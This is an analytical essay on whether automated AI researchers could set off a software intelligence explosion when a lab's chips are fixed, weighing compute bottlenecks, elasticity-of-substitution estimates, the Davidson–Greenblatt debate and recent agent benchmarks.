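The arithmetic supports Eth and Davidson's expectation that automated researchers would vastly outnumber the leading human ones, but it does not show how much research the copies would do.

Today's agents are not yet substitutes for researchers. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although Fable and Astra lead its index of general capabilities. The models may have fallen short because they don't learn on the job as people do. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a test in which frontier models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times without improving, though those models date from July or earlier.

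These results are evidence that a lab could not start a full surge tomorrow by running 100,000 copies of a model. They are weaker evidence about what a lab could do once its models are good enough. A model can also speed up research well before it can replace anyone, as METR found at Anthropic.

Most of the tokens that even a capable copy produces are reasoning, not part of its answer. To estimate how much OpenAI's staff used its models in 2024, Dean assumed eight tokens of reasoning for every token of answer. At that ratio, a copy running at 35 tokens per second writes about four tokens of code or text per second, which is still faster than most people type. A harder problem may need far more reasoning, in which case either the copy takes longer or the lab runs fewer copies.

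Failed attempts use up more compute. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched paid professionals on 15.8% of freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. If failures were random, 15.8% would mean about six attempts for each success. They are probably not random, since an agent that fails at a project once will often fail at it again. Someone also has to pick out the good attempts. This is easier in AI research, where a test score often shows whether an idea worked, but getting the score takes more compute.

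Duplicated work may be the largest loss. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But when two research teams make the same discovery, the second result adds little. A lab's gain from more researchers therefore depends on how well it can divide a problem, coordinate the work and combine the results. Copies of one model may be especially prone to duplicating work, because they have the same training and tend to have the same ideas.

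Economists often represent this by raising the amount of research labor to a power below 1. If a lab with 2,000 human researchers switches on 100,000 copies that run around the clock, the copies work the hours of 420,000 people. If only one attempt in six succeeds, that leaves the equivalent of 70,000 people, or 35 times the human staff. With a power of 0.5, 35 times the labor counts for about 6 times as much research effort, and with a power of 0.3, about 3 times as much. These powers are only illustrations, and Trammell's argument is less favorable than either, because it allows for a cap that no number of additional copies could lift.

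A lab could reduce duplication by running fewer, faster copies. A single copy working 30 times as fast can build on each of its own results, whereas 30 copies may all find the same result. Dean expects labs to move in this direction in 2028 for much the same reason. But fast copies use the chips inefficiently, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

The copies would therefore probably far outnumber the lab's human staff, but be worth much less than their number suggests. The lab could run more by giving them a larger share of its chips. Dean kept the share at 6% because additional copies would have had too few chips for their experiments, which take up 35% of the lab's compute by the end of the forecast.

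## Whether a shortage of chips for experiments would cap the speed-up

A lab running 100,000 copies of an AI researcher would have far more ideas than it could test. The copies could design better experiments and waste less chip time, but once that waste was gone, adding more copies would mostly lengthen the queue for chips.

Progress might then slow down instead of holding steady, because researchers find the easy improvements first and need more tests to find each later one. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote several of the main papers on software explosions, calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the claim that one could happen. He sets out the objection in detail in a 2025 research note, then argues against it.

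OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 give a sense of how severe the shortage could be. On the earlier estimate, a three-month final training run would have occupied about 360,000 H100-equivalents and left 540,000 for other research. The tests that need the most chips are frontier-scale experiments, whose size is a meaningful fraction of the lab's largest training run. A test at 1% of that size would occupy 3,600 H100-equivalents for three months, so OpenAI could have run 150 at a time on the remaining chips. If it had 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, that would be one test for every 670 copies. Tests a hundred times smaller would have been plentiful, since OpenAI could have run 15,000 of them at a time.

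How much a chip shortage would limit the speed-up depends a lot on how much researchers can learn from small tests. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Anson Ho quotes him in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and adds that some methods look bad at small scale but work well at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but this training became very important for larger models. A lab that tested only on small models would have adopted some bad ideas and rejected some of its best ones.

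### A formula with a ceiling

Economists describe this kind of shortage with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it gives the speed of software progress as

speed = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labor, whether human or AI. K, L and the speed are all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters compared with labor at the start.

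The parameter ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ), so it is 1 when ρ is 0 and below 1 when ρ is negative, in which case the two inputs are complements. If chips became 10% more expensive relative to labor, a lab with σ = 0.7 would use about 7% more labor per chip.

To find the ceiling, hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −1, for example, a thousandfold increase in labor makes L^ρ equal to 0.001. Eventually the labor term vanishes and leaves

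maximum speed = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, α is one half and the maximum is 2^(1/|ρ|). At ρ = −0.4 that is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times today's speed. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the Cobb-Douglas form, and the speed has no maximum.

Real chips can run only a limited amount of labor, so the speeds at finite amounts matter more. For a thousandfold increase in labor at ρ = −0.2, L^ρ is 0.25. Averaging that with 1 gives 0.626, and raising 0.626 to the power −5 gives a speed of about 10. The table shows results for other values, with compute fixed and equal weights.

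| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 320 | No ceiling |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

These figures are speeds, not total amounts of progress. A lab with a maximum speed-up of 5.7 could at first make software progress at a rate of nearly six years' worth per year, slowing as new ideas became harder to find. That would be a very large surge, though not an explosion.

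The value of ρ also matters much less at the beginning than later. In the earlier example, where 100,000 copies supplied 35 times the labor of a human staff, the speed is 5.9 at ρ = 0 and 3.3 at ρ = −0.4. If duplicated work reduces that labor to an effective 6 times, the speeds are 2.4 and 2.1, a difference too small to detect in practice.

Near the ceiling, adding researchers barely speeds up research, but doubling the chips for experiments doubles its speed. At ρ = 0 with equal weights, doubling the chips would raise research speed by only 41%. So a lab that hit a low ceiling would have a stronger reason than any other lab to take chips from customers or order new ones.

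### The argument from manufacturing

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this reasoning to argue against a software explosion. They had no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett concluded that if AI research resembled manufacturing, a software explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient.

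Davidson could not tell how the figure of "ten times" was derived. In his reconstruction, a ρ of −0.4 limits the speed to about 6 times today's, and then progress slows as ideas get harder to find. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from a little under 2 to about 100 times today's speed, depending on the industry.

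In Epoch AI's article, Erdil and Barnett also compare AI with other areas of software. AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but accept that it can't show how hard experiments are to replace. AI was also attracting a lot of money and talent during those years, which could have raised both rates.

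Erdil and Barnett also argued that decades of automation in research, from software libraries to AI coding tools, had produced only marginal gains in scientific progress. This argument now looks weaker, since even Tadepalli's lower estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic is more than marginal. They called their own evidence low-quality and did not rule out that AI research has a σ of 1 or more, but they still thought a software explosion should count as unlikely until someone produced better data.

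### Are factories a good guide?

Estimates like Oberfield and Raval's typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two. In a surge, labor might grow a thousandfold while compute stayed the same. Davidson calls it heroic to stretch the formula that far, and adds that economists chose it more for its convenient mathematics than for its fit to data. He is right, but this means that factory data can't establish a ceiling of 60 any more than a ceiling of 6.

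Davidson also argues that inputs become easier to replace over time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nowhere to put them, but after some years the owners can redesign production around them. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why ρ is close to 0 over the long run even when it is clearly negative in the short run. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize a lab in days or weeks instead of decades. They might, but they would still need experiments to find out which low-compute research methods work.

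Davidson also offers a toy example, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. With unlimited AI researchers, a lab could have them work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment, so labor could in principle replace compute completely. Davidson doesn't expect anyone to do this. The example also doesn't help a lab with a fixed set of chips, because AI researchers run on chips themselves and would use vastly more chip time doing the arithmetic than the experiment would have taken.

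#### Smarter and faster researchers

Factory studies can measure the effect of hiring more workers, but none includes workers who think ten times faster or are much cleverer than anyone alive. Davidson expects such researchers to make more progress when compute is short than a larger number of ordinary ones would. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

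If the eight had in mind a lab with the same chips, their answer is hard to reconcile with a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights. Those values cap the speed-up at 5.7, so by their answer a lab full of today's best researchers would already have reached the cap, and nothing smarter could go faster. These are only eight people's guesses, though, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that there is very little data on whether doubling researchers' intelligence is worth as much as doubling their number.

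Smarter researchers get past the ceiling by learning more from each experiment. A researcher who chooses experiments so well that 100 of them are as informative as 200 used to be has, in effect, doubled K. If smarter researchers only come up with more ideas to test, they count as more labor and the ceiling stays where it was.

AI systems have begun to show some of this ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models the company released in 2025. Nobody has estimated how many experiments this improvement in judgment would save.

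#### Is a low ceiling believable?

Davidson also infers ρ from how high he thinks the ceiling is. He finds it implausible that a lab given trillions of superintelligent researchers today, but no new chips, would improve its software less than 10 times as fast as now, and somewhat implausible that it would do so less than 30 times as fast. With equal weights, a ceiling of at least 32 requires ρ to be −0.2 or higher, so he rejects nearly all the economists' estimates.

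Davidson bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what a lab could do with unlimited thinking. Such a lab could combine the savings that he and Eth list, such as smaller experiments, with better-tuned code and much better ideas. A washing machine factory has no equivalent to running a smaller experiment, which is a decent reason to expect the factory's ρ to be lower. But the numbers 10 and 30 are still intuitions about the point in dispute. Davidson says a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum speed, and that somebody should try to make that case.

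### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's next reply builds on the point he made with Eth, that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. In the production function, doubling efficiency doubles both inputs, AI researchers and tests of models at a given level of capability. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress, whatever the value of ρ. Each improvement in efficiency therefore raises the ceiling on speed, so a shortage of chips alone need not stop the feedback loop.

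Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose 2025 paper states the objection in economists' terms, agreed with this reply when readers raised it, but only for the version of their model in which compute is the scarce input. The reply fails in another version, in which the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments.

A lab will normally use better software to train a better model, not to train the old one with less compute. If its largest run occupies 360,000 H100-equivalents for three months, it will still use 360,000 after its software becomes twice as efficient, because it wants the best model it can get. A test at 1% of that run still takes 3,600, so a lab that could run 150 of these tests at a time before the improvement can still run only 150. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that the efficiency gain cancels out because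 it applies equally to the tests and to the training run they inform. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, warned that software progress might not greatly reduce the compute needed for experiments.

Davidson gives two reasons why a chip shortage might not cap the speed-up. First, researchers may not need experiments at 1% of the size of the largest training run if they can learn to extrapolate from 0.1% or 0.01%. Second, he argues that if the number of frontier-scale experiments limited progress, progress should have slowed already, because that number has been falling. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the largest training runs have grown 4 to 5 times a year, while the world's AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3 times a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-scale experiments the world could run would fall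 by between a sixth and a third every year.

The historical answer is weaker than it looks, because labs were also hiring quickly. Adding researchers per experiment can keep progress steady for a while even when experiments are scarce. Davidson later estimated that effective research labor had grown perhaps tenfold over a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and less skilled hires. In the table, ten times the labor multiplies the speed by 2.4 even at ρ = −0.4, which could have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. So progress could have been steady in the past even if there is a hard limit that a lab would reach only when labor grew a hundredfold or more.

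Some evidence also suggests that the compute needed for small tests falls more slowly than the compute needed for large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who estimate that better algorithms have multiplied the efficiency of pre-training, the long first stage of training, by 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. If so, by the time frontier training had become twice as efficient, small tests would have become only about 1.4 times as efficient. Ho makes the related point in Epoch AI's article that some inventions become more valuable as training runs grow, so part of what looks like software progress came from larger runs. A lab with fixed chips would lose that part however many experiments it ran.

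However, a lab could use some efficiency gains to run more experiments instead of training a better model. With software twice as efficient, it could train a model as good as its current best on 180,000 H100-equivalents. A 1% test would then need 1,800, and with 720,000 left for research the lab could run 400 tests at a time instead of 150. The drawback is that its largest model, and so its AI researchers, would stop improving for a while except through fine-tuning and better tools. Nobody knows how long such a pause would be worthwhile, but the lab can partly choose how many frontier-scale experiments it runs.

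The objection depends mainly on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training run. Economists who have tried to estimate ρ from labs' hiring and spending get opposite answers depending on whether they assume this.

### Routes that need few experiments

The production function describes a process limited by its weakest part. Davidson suggests that AI research may be more like a search with several possible paths, where only one has to work. Extrapolating from small tests may be good enough. If it isn't, better scaffolding around existing models could produce large gains, or models could generate the data for training their own successors. Each path has its own ρ, and a lab with ample cognitive labour but few chips would choose the path that uses chips least. The objection holds only if a shortage of compute blocks every path.

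Better data may be the most promising of these paths. Ho thinks much past software progress came from better data, and that gains from data may depend less on the size of the training run than gains from new algorithms do. He thinks it possible that a lab could get an explosion just by building better training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. But generating that data means running models for long periods, which also takes chips.

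The paths can also turn out to be stages of one process, in which case a lab needs all of them to improve. Suppose pre-training and practice on simulated tasks each make up half the cost of producing a model, and AI researchers make the practice 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, and further work on the practice stage would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new network architectures, where checking takes many. Some of the easily checked improvements are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most become twice as fast.

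A short burst of progress could still be useful to a lab. Halving the cost of training without new chips is worth billions of dollars at current budgets, and several such gains in different areas would add up to a substantial surge. But a lab can't count on finding a line of research that keeps yielding gains over five or six orders of magnitude.

### Are labor and compute in balance today?

Every ceiling in the table depends on the starting point. With equal weights, a lab today would gain as much from 1% more research labor as from 1% more compute. When Davidson published his argument, Greenblatt objected that equal gains would be an astonishing coincidence, since compute has grown much faster than labor.

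He imagines a lab with today's chips and a single employee, Bob, who is as capable as the median AI company employee but thinks ten times slower. An economist at Bob's lab could set Bob's labor at 1, assume a ρ of −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers could work only a few times as fast as Bob. Real labs already work far faster than that. Since the formula treats labor and compute alike, an economist at a lab with today's staff and one abacus could wrongly conclude that a modern data centre would speed up its research only a few times.

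Greenblatt also compares the formula with history. Between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, by his estimate. Research labor grew by three or four, so compute per unit of labor grew about 30,000 times. At ρ = −0.4, that would have made an extra 1% of compute about 60 times less valuable relative to an extra 1% of labor. If the two are equally valuable now, extra researchers were almost useless in 2012, and if they were equally valuable in 2012, extra chips are almost useless now, even though labs keep spending enormous sums on both.

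Davidson defended the assumption that researchers and chips are in balance today. Labs pay their best researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input can be close to worthless. But he accepted Greenblatt's historical argument against the simple version of the formula, which made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments, because the number of those experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude.

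Greenblatt's other thought experiment also applies to frontier-scale experiments. Suppose a company had OpenAI's chips, but its staff thought ten times slower and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt expects it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be strange for the benefits of faster and better researchers to stop exactly at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the frontier-scale version. A sceptic can answer that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas today's labs don't have enough. That is possible, but it means human researchers happen to have reached the point where thinking stops being the main limit.

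Greenblatt did sketch a model in which the objection would hold. More compute would always help, but adding labor could speed up research only by some maximum multiple, however many chips the lab had. He found this somewhat plausible but remained sceptical that the maximum could be as low as ten.

The weights deserve more attention than either of them gave them. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up 59 to 75% of a frontier lab's research spending, and use two-thirds as their central figure. For a lab that divides its budget sensibly, that share equals α in the formula. Davidson sets α at one half and calls it less important than ρ, but raising it to two-thirds lowers the ceilings a great deal:

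| ρ | Ceiling with α = 1/2 | Ceiling with α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, a thousandfold increase in labor would then raise the speed only 10-fold instead of 32-fold. Ho and Whitfill find that holding compute fixed in this way cuts the payoff from additional research labor to a third, which they estimate is too little to sustain an explosion. Even if Davidson is right about ρ, a lab could still run short of compute fairly early.

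### The odds of an explosion on fixed hardware

Davidson concluded in 2025 that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a compute shortage would probably not stop a software explosion in its early stages. He wrote that the choice of ρ within this range makes little difference while AI labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. That is true at 10 times, where the speeds in the first table are 2.8 and 3.2, but at 1,000 times they are 10 and 32, a big difference for anyone trying to predict the next year.

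Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite the shortage at 10 to 40%. He defined an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware. Effective training compute combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the software, so if the number of chips is fixed, the software has to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year from chips and software together, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, so Davidson's threshold amounts to about five years of progress in less than one.

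In 2025 Davidson called the objection about frontier-scale experiments unconvincing, but in September 2026 he, Chan and colleagues described the evidence on compute as mixed. They write that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is not possible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, and that it is unclear whether it does. Very small tests may be a poor guide to frontier models, but researchers can already extrapolate from some of them and may get better at it.

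Ho also now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before. In early 2026 he raised his estimate of software progress to about 10 times a year, from the 3 times that earlier studies of an explosion had used, which makes an explosion more likely. But he also concluded that much of this progress had depended on larger training runs, and this outweighed the higher estimate. He gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That is within Davidson's range, although Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong and Davidson expected them to be weak until late.

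## What measurements show about replacing chips with better research

Most values of ρ in this debate come from factory data or intuition. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution with data on AI labs. The paper uses 27 firm-years of data (each is one company in one year) on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

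Their method relies on prices. A lab that wants a given amount of research for the least money will use more of whatever has become cheaper, as far as that input can do the other's job. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, so the change in labs' mix of chips and people should reveal how well one replaces the other:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

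If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a lab would keep the same amount of compute per employee at σ = 0 and use twice as much at σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that a lab would use six times as much. If that is right, chips and researchers replace each other easily, and a surge on fixed hardware has no ceiling of the kind in the earlier tables.

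A second estimate used near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by the compute used in the lab's training runs, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. This estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, so the estimate is in effect zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more near-frontier experiments.

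Both standard errors leave out mistakes in the underlying data. When Whitfill and Wu simulated those mistakes, the standard errors grew to 0.66 and 0.42. The compute estimate could then plausibly lie between 1.3 and 3.9, and the experiments estimate could be as high as 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing.

### What σ implies for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when software progress would become explosive if AI could fully replace human researchers and the number of chips stayed fixed. In their model, A is the quality of the lab's algorithms and F is research effort, which combines compute and labor in the production function described earlier:

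rate of improvement in A = constant × A^φ × F^λ

The exponent φ (phi) describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The parameter γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research effort. The last column of the table uses made-up values of φ = 0.4, λ = 0.7 and γ = 2/3.

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | With the example values |
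|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, so growth explodes |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.63, so it fizzles |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, so it fizzles |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Growth can then explode only if each discovery makes the next ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

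The conditions concern the long run and leave out the savings from experiments that need less compute, which Whitfill and Wu later accepted for the compute version. Whitfill has also said that σ may change over time. If it starts above 1 and falls as labor increases, a surge could run for a while and then fade.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The price of computing fell, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If compute becomes 30% cheaper in a year while the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that run costs 2.8 times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute over the same period. If research input is measured as raw compute, that share grew as the input got cheaper, which suggests that compute was replacing staff. Measuring it as near-frontier experiments suggests instead that labs couldn't do without them,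 because the share grew even as experiments became more expensive.

The weakest input is research compute, which no lab published for those years. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's total research and training compute in 2024, which means everything else used about nine times as much compute as final training, instead of a third as much. The training figure in the press report may include many experimental runs.

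Assuming that the ratio never changed implies that every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in 2024 as in 2014, and Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Using the wrong constant ratio would not affect σ, because multiplying every lab's research compute by the same number changes only the constant in the equation.

The problem is worse than the footnote suggests. The experiments version holds training compute constant, and research compute is always a third of training compute, so only headcount can vary with prices. The −0.10 therefore provides no independent information about experiments. It shows that, for training runs of a given size, labs did not employ fewer people when staff became more expensive relative to chips. Well-funded companies hiring as fast as they could would show the same pattern whether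 or not thinking can replace experiments.

The 2.58 estimate also has problems. If research compute grew more slowly than training runs, as the growth rates in the previous section imply, the fixed ratio overstates the rise in compute per employee and inflates σ. The headcounts include sales and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49 (standard error 0.67). Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether growth can explode. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, within the range that Davidson thought most likely.

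Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a 2026 paper with Cunningham and others that describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. That seems right, since neither estimate shows whether large experiments are the scarce input.

### Did past software gains depend on scale?

A lab with a fixed supply of chips could not rely on methods that help only in large training runs, so it also matters how much of past software progress came from those methods.

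The speed of that progress is uncertain. In Epoch AI's review, Ho estimates it at tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The studies he reviewed have error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. They rely on guesses about how much compute went into each model, and they can't fully measure improvements in post-training, the later stages of training that include learning to reason.

The method can be unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year. Most of the studies also ignore differences in software quality between labs. Whitfill has argued that, because of these differences, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of one of Ho's published estimates.

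Ho also finds it hard to see what could have produced such large gains. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. He therefore credits much of the gain to better data and larger training runs.

The best evidence on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of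 21.7, but the improvements together achieved only a factor of 7.9 because they overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two network designs at several sizes, the Transformer behind today's language models and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one that took larger models. By extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a correction in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else in the reconstruction multiplies efficiency by only about 2.6.

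Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean for a lab that stops adding chips. Normally economists multiply software quality A by training compute T to get capability. In an extreme case of scale dependence, the formula would be

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 doesn't increase capability, because the lab doesn't have the compute to use the better algorithms. This limit would apply even to a lab that needed no experiments.

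Gundlach's results are not conclusive evidence that the simple multiplication is wrong, although Cunningham and colleagues think they are. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho finds the results suggestive but points out that the study did not test better data or post-training. He also notes that models improved a lot over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

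There is also some evidence of fast progress at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At the 1.5-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small models, it would have fallen only 17-fold. The two estimates cover different periods, and many people were competing to reach this one target, so the 700-fold figure may overstate how much small models improved in general. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that software progress nearly stops without larger training runs.

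Scale dependence could even help a lab in a surge. If its AI researchers found another invention like the Transformer, the lab could immediately use it on millions of H100-equivalents and get the large gain. Small tests might be enough to spot such an invention. The Transformer's growing lead was visible in models thousands of times smaller than today's, at least to researchers who knew what to look for.

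### Experiments on fixed budgets

A more direct test would be to give research teams different numbers of chips and compare how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs assign staff and experimental compute to teams at random. Since that would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents in place of the staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

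We would probably learn very little about ρ from the survey. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41% at ρ = 0, by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 33% at ρ = −1, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. An experiment with AI agents is more promising because a lab could vary the amount of labor a thousandfold, which would make the predictions for different values of ρ differ widely.

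Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomized trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed such trials among the things labs should still do. Several groups have meanwhile tested AI agents on limited budgets, but for other purposes.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares the research judgment of AI systems with that of human experts. An AI "researcher" chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent implements them. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on a single H100 over 120 hours of elapsed time, so the researcher can use the chip for only a third of the run and has to choose which experiments to run. This isolates the skill that could get more research out of a fixed stock of chips. But measuring how far that skill replaces chips would require repeating the test with different computing budgets, such as 4 and 400 hours. The experiments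 are also tiny compared with those at the scale of a large lab. A test at 1% of OpenAI's largest training run, on the earlier estimate, would use about 200,000 times as much computing.

Today's agents sometimes fail to use even the budget they have. In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could always check their remaining money, chip time and hours, yet both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One stopped seven hours early, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected its paper again. Another ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110. More chips would not have helped these agents much, because they lacked the judgment or persistence to use what they had.

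METR (2026) tested six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March and had continuous access to four servers of H100 chips. METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then looked for each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money.

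The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements but then fell behind what people would have achieved with the same money. Stronger models have come out since, so the horizons are probably longer now.

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even with free AI labor, the same work would have cost only 10 to 30% less. METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments, and an agent that had to pay for each test might have run fewer. Still, these agents used plentiful chips to make up for limited judgment, and a surge on fixed hardware would need the opposite.

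### How much has AI sped up research?

Labs have greatly increased both their AI labor and their chips in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the extra experiments could have come from either the agents or the added computing power.

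A security problem at OpenAI provides some evidence of how scarce chips are. On August 7 the company restricted work on its new Astra model to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers quickly moved other work onto about 85% of the freed chips. They evidently had experiments waiting, so the extra chips were useful. OpenAI reported where the chips went but not how much the research suffered, so the episode doesn't measure how much the extra chips helped.

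Randomized trials of AI assistance have become nearly impossible. METR (2026) found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. When it began repeating the study in August 2025, so many developers refused to work without AI that it could no longer trust the results. Researchers have turned to surveys instead. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3.

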